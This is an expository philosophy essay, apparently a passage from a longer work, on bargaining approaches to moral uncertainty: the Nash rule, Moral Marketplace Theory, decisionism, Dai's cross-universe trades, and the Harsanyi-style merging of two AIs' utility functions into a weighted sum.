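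If you accept every exchange and your preferences aren't circular, you must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is fanatical. You could avoid this by refusing one of the exchanges. But the person making the offers can raise the multiplier from ten to a trillion, or to any other number. If you refuse no matter how high it goes, then at that point no increase in the payoff can make up for a very small reduction in the chance of getting it. Beckstead calls this timidity. The remaining option is to accept every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last, which makes your preferences circular.

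Beckstead's argument concerns uncertainty about facts, but we can ask the same question about credences in theories. In a choice between two options, with the frontier version of the disagreement point, the Nash rule is as timid as a rule can be. If Heiyau's credence in the insect theory falls from 2% to 1%, the insect project's chance halves, and no increase in the number of insects can restore it. Someone who thinks that fanaticism is the worst problem for MEC may accept this. But the same timidity leaves the meat-eater with a 60% chance of doing something on a par with cannibalism, and there it looks much less attractive.

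### Two verdicts from the same authors

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that rescales the theories to have the same range or variance. They found the two approaches about equally good at ignoring hopeless options. They preferred MEC because the Nash rule has a form of moral risk aversion and because its advice depends on how many decisions go into one bargain. They thought the most plausible way to resist their conclusion was to appeal to fanaticism.

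The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining. According to its abstract, the Nash model behaves in many of the ways that people had hoped a moral parliament would, but so does the rescaled version of MEC, and it is unclear which is superior. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford still lists the paper with an older abstract that tentatively ranks MEC higher, and Hänni and Popper reported in 2023 that even the originators of the bargaining approach considered MEC more plausible.

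Abdullah's grants support the later verdict. With equal credences, the Nash rule and equal ranges both select the disease eradication if he considers only the frontier, and the cash transfers if he considers the whole menu. If the fifth application arrives and he considers only the frontier, both select the leaflets. To use equal ranges he must choose which options to measure the range over, and to use the Nash rule he must choose a disagreement point. A bad choice does similar damage in each case. The objection about moral risk aversion is weaker than it first appears, because MEC can't satisfy people who insist on splitting their donations either. The draft's stronger objection is that bargaining over one decision can give different advice from bargaining over several, and no choice of unit or exponent will fix that.

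## Giving each theory a share of the resources

If bargaining between his two theories failed, James could divide his £1 million between them and spend each share as its theory recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues base an account of moral uncertainty, Moral Marketplace Theory, on this fallback. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representative ranks outcomes as the theory does and may spend the share on anything the person could spend it on. Representatives may also sign contracts about how they will use their shares, but each signs only if their theory ranks the result above what would happen if everyone spent separately. The person then carries out the representatives' spending decisions and contracts.

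The idea goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant described "internal bargaining", in which a person divides their money and time among sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory. Plant gave no formula and relied on readers' everyday sense of how people haggle. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd modelled the theories as property owners in a free market. Lloyd finished a first draft before reading Plant's post or the earlier posts in which Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sketched similar ideas. The three-author version appeared in the journal *Ergo* in August 2025.

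### Splitting a fortune

In a case called Torn Up, Jane wants to give away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children abroad is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If *d* per cent of the money goes to deworming, the first theory's score is 5*d* + (100 − *d*), or 100 + 4*d*, and the second's is 500 − 4*d*. If the two scales are comparable, the average weighted by credence is 260 + 0.8*d*. This average rises with every dollar moved to deworming, so under MEC Jane should give all her money to deworming and none to the soup kitchens.

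In the marketplace, one representative spends 60% of the fortune on deworming and the other spends 40% on soup kitchens. Any change that one would welcome is worse for the other, so they sign no contract and Jane splits her money 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the principle behind this split Proportionality: someone with *x*% credence in a theory should use *x*% of her resources as that theory recommends.

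The Nash rule also divided James's donation in proportion to his credences, but Lloyd shows that this result depends on the theories' attitudes to risk. Suppose that the theory with 60% credence is risk-averse and values *h* per cent of the money at √(*h*/100), while its rival is neutral about risk. If the fallback is the random dictator, the risk-averse theory faces a 40% chance of getting nothing, and would be equally satisfied with a guaranteed 36%. This weakens its bargaining position, and the Nash rule gives it only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's caution should reduce its influence. Caution doesn't reduce the theory's share in the marketplace, because the fallback there is a guaranteed 60%.

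The marketplace also partly resolves an objection that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised to their own rule, which treats a weighted coin toss as no worse than splitting the money. In the marketplace, the money is split unless the representatives agree otherwise, and a representative who values every pound equally has no reason to agree to a coin toss. But both representatives would still agree to the toss if it came with the £1,000 bonus offered to James.

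### When separate spending is wasted

Sometimes the theories' spending cancels out. In Procreation, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people gravely harms them. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her savings that go to each, the scores are

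total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*.

If the representatives spend their halves separately, one funds fertility, the other funds contraception, and both theories score 0, the same as if Jane had spent nothing. Yet neither representative can do better by changing only its own spending. If the anti-natalist half goes to contraception, the total utilitarian representative gets 0 by funding fertility and −3.5 by funding nets. If the anti-natalist half goes to nets, the total utilitarian representative gets 6.5 by funding fertility and only 3 by funding nets too. The anti-natalist faces the same payoffs. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does the best it can and together they do worse. A binding contract to spend everything on nets gives both theories 3.

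Other contracts would also benefit both sides, so the paper uses Nash's product of gains to choose among them. With a fallback of 0 for each theory, the product is (3*m*)² − (10*f* − 10*c*)². It reaches its maximum of 9 when all the money goes to nets.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as the exponents in this product. In the marketplace the exponents are equal, and credence matters only because it determines what each theory owns if there is no deal. Suppose Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is 80%. Separate spending would then score 6 on total utilitarianism and −6 on anti-natalism. Putting everything into nets would score only 3 on total utilitarianism, so its representative would refuse. Maximizing the Nash product instead gives a contract that puts about 56% of the money into fertility and 44% into nets. All the money goes to nets only if her credence in total utilitarianism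 is between about 45% and 55%.

With these scores, some deal is always worthwhile, even if one theory has £1,000 and the other £1. Plant suspected that the richer theory might ignore the poorer one's efforts in such a case instead of compromising, but for every pound that the anti-natalist withdraws from contraception, the total utilitarian can withdraw one from fertility. Those two pounds were cancelling out, and both theories gain when the money goes to nets.

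Lloyd's earlier version chooses between contracts without using numerical scores, so it can include theories that have none. A contract is eligible if it leaves nobody worse off than the fallback and nobody could improve on it without loss to someone else. Each eligible contract gets a fraction from each representative, which is the share of eligible contracts, counting the contract itself, that the representative ranks no higher than that contract. Theеligible contract whose lowest fraction is largest wins. If one representative ranks three eligible contracts X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, then Y wins, because it gets two thirds from both while X and Z each get one third from one of them. The 2025 paper goes back to Nash's formula and covers only theories that have numerical scores.

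### Choices that cannot be divided

Some resources are useless when divided. In the Mining Safari case, a flood has trapped ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and you have enough bricks to block only one shaft. You think two views are equally likely to be right: Peter Singer's, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

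| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Giving each theory half the bricks would kill all the animals. Instead, each representative gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning the decision equal to the credence in their theory. Without a contract, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to block neither, whoever wins. In the story, six giraffes and twelve canaries then survive, which by the paper's own values should score 18 and 9 rather than 16 and 8. Either pair of scores beats the lottery.

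Abdullah's grants have the same structure. The fallback is again the random dictator lottery, worth 15 and 5 at equal credences, so the agreement is again a 78% chance of the disease eradication (a3) and a 22% chance of the leaflets (a2). If Abdullah can partly fund proposals and the benefits are proportional to the funding, he should divide his budget in those proportions.

The migraine research (a4) makes no difference, because no representative would choose it. But the fifth application, which scores 21 on the all-species view and −100 on the humans-only view, still weakens the humans-only representative's bargaining position. The all-species representative would fund it if they won, because it scores one point more than the leaflets on their view. The fallback therefore becomes 15.5 on the all-species view and −45 on the humans-only view, and the humans-only representative agrees to fund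 the leaflets for certain to avoid it.

Equal exponents also make the result depend again on how theories are counted. Suppose Abdullah divides the all-species view into two identical copies, each with 25% credence. The lottery stays the same, but the product now has three factors, two of which are the all-species gain. The leaflets' chance rises from 22% to 30%, and with ten copies it would be 40%. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the choice between equal and unequal exponents is unimportant for their purposes, but Plant had listed robustness to how theories are divided as a merit of internal bargaining. Using credences as exponents would restore that robustness, but credence would then count twice, in the lottery and in the exponents.

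The two representatives can't agree on a contract that benefits both in Trolley, the earlier case in which a man could be pushed in front of a trolley. One wants the chance of a push to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. So the lottery goes ahead, with its one in ten chance of a push, even though you are 90% sure that pushing him would violate his rights.

In the paper's alternative, the pretended lottery, the person does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. Under that rule, Abdullah funds the disease eradication at any credence in the all-species view from about 8% to 68%. The three authors disagree about randomising, so the paper leaves the choice open. In the 2022 papers, Lloyd adopted the lottery, but Plant found it unappealing in a choice between meat and salad because it ignores how much more the choice matters on one view. Plant preferred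 a deal in which the meat-eating theory gives way at dinner and gets something in return later.

Choosing the most probable outcome conflicts with the proportional split that inspired the theory. Suppose Jane's fortune is ten equally valuable paintings that she can give away but not sell. Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each painting, so deworming would get six on average. With more and smaller items, the division would approach 60 to 40. If Jane instead takes the most probable outcome each time, deworming gets all ten. The soup kitchens would then get 40% of her fortune if she held it in cash, but nothing if she held it in paintings.

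### Demanding theories

Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away most of their wealth to those in desperate need. On common-sense morality, doing so is admirable but optional. In Nets or Wheels, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him for the money to save a child's life. He is confident of common-sense morality but has some credence in Singer's view. Donating is permissible on both views, while buying the car may be gravely wrong. MEC therefore seems to require him to donate everything, however small his credence in Singer's view.

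In the marketplace, if George has 10% credence in Singer's view, Singer's representative owns 10% of the savings and donates it. The common-sense representative doesn't mind whether George keeps or donates the other 90%, and Singer's representative has nothing to offer for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either use of that money is appropriate, so George may give away a tenth of his savings or all of them. Plant reached a similar result, but expected George to give slightly more than a tenth, since common-sense morality also favours some giving. How much a person is morally required to do then depends on her credence in demanding theories, which seems a sensible compromise.

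However, George gets this freedom from the stipulation, not the bargaining. The common-sense representative can't gain from any agreement, so every option has a Nash product of zero and the formula can't rank them. One of Nash's conditions, as stated in the paper, rules out any outcome that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. That appears to require George to donate everything. And if common-sense morality ranks the donation higher because it is more admirable, its representative will also want to donate.

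George can keep most of his savings without a special stipulation if common-sense morality gives some weight to his own plans, so that donating involves a loss on that view too. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC in a similar way, by counting a person's reasons to look after her own interests. Leora Sung objects that, if such reasons counted, it would sometimes be wrong for people to make sacrifices that they ought to be free to make.

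### Why credence should bring ownership

The paper acknowledges that its theory "builds in" Proportionality as the default. But Jane wanted to know how much of her money each theory should control, and assuming that each one already owns a share equal to its credence is not much of an answer. One would expect a theory of moral uncertainty to derive the split from something else.

They argue mainly by analogy with a market. Lloyd points out that every society has too few resources to satisfy everyone, and that property and trade deal with this elegantly. Moral uncertainty is also partly a problem of scarcity. A surgeon wondering whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others would have no dilemma if there were plenty of organs. Markets can also settle conflicts over conduct. If Lloyd knows an embarrassing secret about you and may legally repeat it, you can pay for a non-disclosure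 agreement that leaves you both better off.

This is a good argument for letting theories trade, but it does not support any particular starting shares. Trade can improve on an unfair distribution as easily as on a fair one. Lloyd says that each theory should start with its fair share, but does not explain why credence is the right measure of fairness. As Sepielli pointed out about equal say, nobody can be unfair to a theory. The secret example also shows how much depends on the initial rights. You have to pay only because the law allows Lloyd to gossip, and if it protected your privacy, Lloyd would have to pay you. The fifth application is so damaging for the same reason. The all-species representative has the right to fund a project that is disastrous on the humans-only view, so the humans-only representative must make concessions to prevent it. The marketplace lacks the limits that actual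 property law places on what owners may do to their neighbours.

The authors also think many people would intuitively split the money in Torn Up. They note that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Open Philanthropy, have promised to give away billions of dollars in a way that seems to follow Proportionality. But Open Philanthropy divides its money between "worldviews" that combine moral and factual beliefs, so it is not a clear example of dividing money between moral theories. Plant points out that a donor with a single moral theory may also split their giving between causes, because the first dollars given to a cause often do more good than later ones.

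Lloyd considers whether the intuition is just a bias, like one seen in investors. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, but they put four fifths into stocks if the numbers are reversed. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investing. This is one philosopher's report, and it gives people who don't share the intuition no reason to change their minds.

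A better reason to accept proportional shares is that they provide a clear disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose a disagreement point by looking for one that gives good results, whereas in the marketplace each theory keeps its share. This doesn't penalise a theory for being cautious, and it limits how much money a far-fetched theory can control. Two AIs considering a merger would not need to assume such shares, because they already own resources and would keep them if the talks failed.

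### Moral doubt and factual doubt

Dividing resources by credence looks like a mistake if people should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts, as the usual argument for MEC assumes. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home, rather than taking part of one. The marketplace's defenders reply that the two kinds of doubt differ.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give three reasons for doubting the analogy, though they consider none of them decisive against MEC. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral theories may have no common unit. They also find it more natural to look for the best compromise between moral theories than for the best gamble on which one is true. Their third reason, that the analogy conflicts with Proportionality, will persuade only people who already accept Proportionality.

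Lloyd also argues that moral errors, unlike luck in gambling, don't average out over many decisions. Someone who bets on a die thousands of times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected winnings, but a moral theory that is wrong about one decision is wrong about every other decision of exactly the same kind. This removes one justification for MEC, though not the main one, since most defenders of expected utility also apply it to decisions that people face only once.

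Plant compares two choices. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, you can save one life for certain or convert someone to a religion. You think the religion has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and if it is, saving a soul is worth as much as saving a billion lives. The second option in each choice has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so MEC favours it. Plant thinks it is a mistake to choose the conversion but not to gamble on the lives. In the marketplace, a religion with one-in-a-million credence gets a millionth of your money, no matter how much a soul would be worth if the religion were true.

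People who share that reaction have a reason to treat the two kinds of doubt differently, but they must be able to tell the two apart. The same problem arose for the Nash rule in Heiyau's case, where how much she should spend on insects depends on whether her doubt about them is factual or moral.

It can be worth spending resources to reduce either kind of doubt. The marketplace's representatives are already certain of their theories, but Lloyd argues that they would still value an investigation because each expects it to prove them right. In one example, the representatives of two equally credible theories agree on a compromise worth 900 to each, while either would get 1,000 by controlling all the resources. Each would therefore give up as much as 100 to consult an infallible oracle about which theory is true. MEC sets the same limit in this case, but the marketplace arrives at it only because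 both representatives are sure that the oracle will confirm their own theory, and at least one of them is wrong.

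## Deciding how many choices go into one bargain

Moral theories can trade concessions across decisions only if they settle those decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with an example called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction work is much better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense view, helping the homeless is slightly better than the extinction work, but killing one is much worse than letting two die. In the table, the utilitarian score comes first in each pair.

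| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny makes the two decisions separately, each is a choice between two options that her theories rank in opposite orders. Under the Nash rule, she then tosses a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are equally likely, so the expected result is (0, 0). One time in four, she kills someone and also gives the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both views.

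If Jenny makes the decisions together, the utilitarian side can give way on the killing, where it has 1 point at stake, in return for the donation, where it has 19. The common-sense side has the opposite stakes. The disagreement point is set at the worst score on the frontier for each theory, (−10, −10). Letting two die and funding the extinction work scores 9 on both theories, a gain of 19 for each, so the product of the gains is 361. No other option or lottery has as high a product, so Jenny chooses this one. She would make the same choices at any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%.

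If she still makes each choice separately, it does not help to replace the coin tosses with the most probable outcome, as Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest for choices that cannot be divided. At equal credences, all four combinations are permissible, including the one that scores −9 twice. At 51% credence in utilitarianism, she kills the one and funds the extinction work, just as she would under My Favourite Theory.

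Bundling can also change which grant Abdullah makes. Suppose he must also choose a caterer for schools his programme runs. On the all-species view, a vegetarian caterer scores 60 and one that serves meat scores 0. On the humans-only view, the vegetarian caterer scores 0 and the other scores 1. If he decides separately, using the frontier version of the disagreement point, he funds the disease eradication (a3) and tosses a coin for the caterer. That averages 45 on the all-species view and 9.5 on the humans-only view. If he decides together, the option with the largest product is the cash transfers (a1) with the vegetarian caterer, which scores 70 and 10. Both scores are higher because the grant that is best on the humans-only view outweighs the loss of the caterer that serves meat on that view. But it is odd that the case for eradicating a disease should depend on whether Abdullah is also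 choosing a caterer.

Bundling two identical rounds of grants would change nothing, because every possible gain would double and the same grant would win. Theories can trade only when the bundled decisions matter to them in different proportions.

### Why a fixed scale avoids the problem

If the exchange rate between Jenny's theories is fixed, MEC gives her the same advice whether she makes the two choices together or separately. Suppose a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other. Killing gains 1 utilitarian point and loses 19 common-sense points, so she should let the two die. The extinction work gains 19 utilitarian points and loses 1 common-sense point, so she should fund it. These separate calculations lead her to (9, 9), because expected choiceworthiness is a sum and she can maximise each part on its own. This requires both theories to treat the decisions as separable,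 so that the value of the donation doesn't depend on whether she has killed anyone.

MEC loses this advantage if the exchange rate changes between decisions. If Jenny uses a narrow normalisation, which rescales the theories within each decision, every option ties. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that normalised MEC has a small-worlds problem too. My Favourite Theory can also lead to a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* extends this objection to other rules that avoid comparing value across theories, including the Borda count and variance normalisation. A fixed scale avoids the problem when decisions are separable. If every choice maximises the same weighted sum, no other series can score higher on every theory, because its weighted sum would then be higher too.

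Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the dependence on bundling the problem of small worlds, after a similar problem in decision theory. In principle, the right model of a person's situation is the largest one, which includes every decision she will ever face, but nobody can use it. A practical theory must therefore give roughly the same answer across a wide variety of smaller models, since none of them is privileged, and the Nash rule does not.

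### One dinner or a whole life

Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament. Kira could convene it for one dinner, for her dinners in general, or for everything she will ever do. Separate votes can produce a series of decisions that every theory's delegates reject, as with the three proposals that each passed by two to one. This happens because delegates can't concede now, on a vote that matters little to their theory, in exchange for getting their way later.

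A single vote on a whole life would avoid this, but nobody could work out its result. The delegates would have to foresee every choice the person might face and every way her moral views might change. If she is evenly torn today but might be 80% utilitarian in ten years, the plan would need a branch for that.

Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when convening the parliament seems appropriate, such as for decisions with well-defined options and non-trivial moral stakes. This makes the parliament usable, but Jenny would go wrong by following this recommendation. By common sense, a killing and a donation are two separate matters, each with well-defined options and serious stakes, so she would convene the parliament twice and miss the trade.

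Leaving out trivial decisions also removes some of the best opportunities for trade, because a decision can be trivial under one theory and serious under another. Kira's choice of dinner, for example, is minor if only human welfare counts, but not if pigs and clams count too. Before she can decide whether dinner belongs on the agenda, she has to choose which theory to judge the stakes by.

Plant thinks the problem shows only that planning is hard. In a case called Road Ahead, a student has 40% credence in a theory that gives priority to reducing existential risk and 60% in one that gives priority to poverty. She must choose a career in AI safety research or international development and decide where to donate. If she considers each decision alone, she splits her donations 40 to 60 and tries to split her career the same way, which would probably make her bad at both jobs. If she considers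 them together, she can specialise in one field and give more of her money to the other cause. For example, if her donations would do as much good as her career, she could work in development and give 80% of the money to AI safety, which would then receive 40% of her total resources.

Plant points out that planning a life is already complicated for people with no moral doubts, and that they shouldn't respond by adopting simplistic rules. But they can take unrelated decisions one at a time and lose nothing, whereas a bargaining rule can give a different answer when decisions are considered separately, even if they have no effect on each other. Jenny can easily compare her four options, but she needs to know whether they are the ones she should be comparing.

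### Plans a person can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues draw the boundary using a principle they call decisionism, on which a person's options are the plans she can decide on in her present situation. They base it on earlier work by Hedden. No one can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless she is about to die. But almost anyone can decide to let two people die and fund the extinction work. Jenny should therefore compare all four combinations, and only this combination is permissible.

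This is better than common sense because it explains why whole-life bargains are too large and why Jenny's two decisions belong together. The boundary is still vague, and Kaczmarek and colleagues don't try to say exactly what being able to decide involves. Someone who can't plan her whole life in detail can still decide tonight never to eat meat again and to give away a tenth of her income. If such policies count as plans, even choosing an ordinary dinner could require a bargain that covers her choices for the next fifty years.

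Decisionism also needs a rule against bargains that are too small. Jenny can decide on a combined plan, but she can also decide to let two people die and leave the donation for later. To conclude that only one combination is permissible, we must assume that she should include as much as she can in the bargain. This could be exhausting for someone who remembers many choices and has time to consider them.

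A more serious problem is that a principled boundary doesn't guarantee a good compromise. Suppose Jenny hears about the $1 million only after she has dealt with the killing. She never gets to decide on a combined plan, so she faces two separate bargains and two coin tosses. If the catering contract arrives a month after Abdullah has made his grant, he has already funded the disease eradication and has nothing left to trade. Under decisionism the choice of model is no longer arbitrary, but smaller models can still lead to very different decisions from the grandest one.

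Letting theories owe each other favours can recover some of the lost trades. Plant suggests that the stronger theory could usually overpower the weaker one in a single decision, but has reason not to, because it may benefit from the weaker theory's cooperation later. This requires no detailed plan for the future, but someone must keep track of the favours and decide what happens if the person stops believing a theory that is owed one.

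Decisionism requires larger bargains of an agent that can plan much further ahead than a person. An agent that could decide on a plan for every situation it might meet would have to hold one whole-life bargain at the start, which decisionism does not require of people. It might then behave as if it had permanently fixed the weights on its theories. Its initial credences would matter a great deal, because it could benefit from later moral learning only if its original plan allowed for it, whereas a person who begins with foolish credences can correct them before her next parliament.

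Decisionism also implies that two agents with the same credences and the same decisions ahead of them should sometimes act differently. An agent that can consider both of Jenny's decisions should let the two people die, while one that can consider only the first should toss a coin over whether to kill. Giving the second agent more memory would change what it should do about the killing, even though the donation has no bearing on it. A defender could reply that what an agent ought to do always depends partly on its abilities. That is plausible when the agent lacks an ability it needs to carry out an act, but both agents are able to refrain from killing.

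### Trading across possible universes

A bargain can also include decisions that a person will never face. In 2014 Dai argued that delegates would trade influence between different ways the universe might turn out. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and therefore perhaps an unlimited amount of life. Dai took the best current estimate to be a finite total of roughly 10¹²⁰ operations.

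Dai imagines two people, Tom and Eve. Before this estimate is made, they think the universe is equally likely to be limited to 10¹²⁰ operations or to be vastly larger. Tom is a total utilitarian who gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve all his money, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that she will give him $100,000 if it is vast. Tom gladly accepts these unequal terms because far more is at stake for him in a vast universe. The universe then turns out to be small, so he has to give Eve the $1 million.

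Delegates inside one person could make a similar deal. Suppose utilitarian and egoist delegates have equal numbers of seats, and the universe is equally likely to be vast or small. Controlling the person's actions is worth 1,000 to the utilitarians if the universe is vast and 1 if it is small, and 1 to the egoists either way. Without a deal, each side has half the influence in both cases, which gives the utilitarians an expected value of about 250 and the egoists 0.5. Under the Nash rule, the utilitarians would take about three quarters of the influence in a vast universe and none in a small one, raising the expected values to about 375 and 0.625. If the universe is small, the person should then act as an egoist, even though she still has 50% credence in utilitarianism.

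The argument assumes that the person once gave both sizes a non-negligible probability, that one theory's stakes grow much faster than the other's as the universe gets larger, and that delegates may trade influence between possibilities. The most contested premise is that she should honour a deal her delegates would have made, even though she never consulted them at the time. Dai connects this premise with updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in.

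Every deal in a moral parliament is imaginary, including the one that saves Jenny from two coin tosses, so a defender of bargaining can't dismiss a deal based on past beliefs just because nobody made it. The defender needs to explain why deals based on present beliefs count and deals based on past beliefs don't. Dai adds that if theories may not trade, a person will sometimes choose an option that some of her theories consider worse than another and none consider better.

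The same reasoning could make a person's duties depend on how influential they are. Before knowing how influential the person will be, delegates for a theory of strict personal duties might give up their say over powerful people in return for control over everyone else. Suppose influence is log-normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The least influential three quarters of people have only about 37% of the total influence, so delegates who want to maximise welfare might accept the trade. Ordinary people would then keep their promises, while presidents would break theirs when doing so served the greater good. This may be a reason to distrust the argument, since few people would accept such an arrangement just because it was agreed before anyone knew who they were.

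### Should the losing theory pay?

One objection to Dai's argument is that deals should respond to new facts instead of redistributing influence unconditionally. But Tom and Eve's deal already responds to the facts by giving Tom more influence if the universe is vast and less if it is small, which is what they both want.

Another objection is that ordinary learning already explains why our priorities should change, without any imaginary deal. A philanthropist who discovers that the universe is vast should spend more on the distant future, because the opportunities there are better than expected, and less if the universe turns out to be small. This is a good objection if the philanthropist can compare the theories' stakes on a common scale. In a parliament, however, new facts about the stakes don't change the number of seats, so influence shifts only if the delegates trade. The two accounts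 can also give different advice. Even a universe limited to 10¹²⁰ operations allows an enormous future, so a utilitarian could still have very high stakes in it on a common scale, whereas Dai's deal leaves the utilitarian delegates with nothing.

A deal also fails if one side can't keep it. People who make huge sacrifices for the distant future may become less productive for years, so egoist delegates might be unable to deliver much extra effort in a vast universe. The utilitarian delegates would then have less reason to give up their influence in a small universe. A smaller deal is still possible, since most people could transfer some money.

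It is also unclear when the utilitarian delegates should give up control. A person who thinks the universe is probably small may still think it could be vast. She doesn't know which universe she is in, so she can't give the utilitarians control in one case and withhold it in the other. If a vast universe matters a trillion times as much to them as a small one, they might refuse to yield until she is almost certain that the universe is small.

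The most direct repair is for a person to honour the deals her delegates would have made if they had already had her present evidence, rather than the deals they would have made with her old evidence. Utilitarian delegates who knew that the universe was small would never have traded away their influence there, so they keep it. This removes the puzzle, but it also cancels every bet between theories, because the losing side would never have agreed to the bet if it had known the result. Delegates could still trade between decisions, as Jenny's do, but they couldn't insure each other against how the world turns out.

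In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later post, Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. But when richard_ngo (2019) asked *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* on an online forum, Dai replied that the puzzle was still a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general. Dai had also come to doubt the parliament itself, and thought there might be no correct way to handle moral uncertainty.

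Decisionism offers a partial answer. A person can't decide now on a plan for the past, so she owes nothing under deals that her delegates never considered. But she can decide today what to do if astronomers discover that the universe is larger or smaller than they thought, and her delegates can bargain over that plan. However, if her options after the discovery are again whatever plans she can then decide on, the losing theory's delegates can demand a new bargain, and the winning theory's delegates can't hold them to the old one.

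## Merging the utility functions of two agents

Delegates inside one mind can't hold each other to a bargain, but two AIs might bind themselves to one by building the merged agent that Dai proposed, which maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Inspecting this agent once, during construction, seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they all do so. This process might not produce a single agent, because once only two groups remain, nobody is left to act as the third party.

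In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the related proposal that two agents who meet should put their utility functions on a common scale, add them, and then both maximise the sum. Each agent offers the other influence over its own decisions.

Armstrong's proposal followed an attempt at the institute to find one rule that would both settle negotiations and combine moral theories. The group learned a lot about the difficulties but solved very few of them. A weighted sum seemed clearly correct, but every way of setting the weights had problems. The weighting that Lockhart proposed for moral theories, which gives each party's utilities the same range, had the most good properties, though Armstrong called it "very silly".

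Armstrong objected that abstract scales of this kind don't account for power. Suppose a galaxy-spanning republic meets a slug that may own one leaf. If their utilities count equally after rescaling, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes to the slug, which the republic would never accept.

### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

The usual justification for a weighted sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each member of a group, and the group itself, has preferences between lotteries that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also shares any member's preference that no other member opposes, all the weights can be positive.

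The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that a lottery's value to the group depends only on its expected score for each member. The group must also value a coin toss between two lotteries at the average of their values. Any function of the members' scores that always averages this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

The conditions rule out some compromises that the members might like. For example, a merged agent that meets them can't rank a coin toss between funding the cash transfers (a1) and funding the leaflets (a2) above both of those options, even if its builders think the coin toss would be fairer.

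Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) weaken this assumption by requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences only for gambles on which everyone's probabilities converge. An example is a bet on whether a distant decimal place of tomorrow's temperature is odd, since almost anyone would put the chance near one half. The group's utility function is still a weighted sum, but the theorem no longer constrains how the group's beliefs relate to those of its members.

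Two AIs might reasonably question why their successor should meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Another argument for a weighted sum doesn't assume that the successor meets them. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post that restates a result of Armstrong's, requires only that the parties can randomise between any two policies. Any policy on the Pareto frontier then maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected scores, with no negative weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves much the same thing for a machine that serves two owners.

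The reason can be seen on a graph with each party's score on one axis. Lotteries fill in any dents in the set of attainable scores, so every point on the frontier has a straight line that touches the set there and keeps the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights. Many such lines can pass through a corner, so different weights can select the same point, while a straight edge lies along a single line, so the same weights fit every point on it.

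Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* objected that it describes a good outcome without explaining how to reach it. No sum with fixed weights can reproduce Nash's bargaining rule, for example, because the weights that match the rule's choices change with the available options. One commenter asked why anyone would calculate a Nash agreement, derive weights from it, and then build an agent to find the same answer again.

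The post's defenders replied that people who know how likely they are to face each set of options can compare whole policies instead of single choices, and that the best policies do maximise a fixed sum. This reply works better for AIs than for people, because it requires the whole-life bargain that no person can calculate, while two AIs might manage a rough version of it. The AIs would also benefit from the extra step, since an agent that maximises a fixed sum can make decisions that its builders never discussed.

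### Corners, edges and ties

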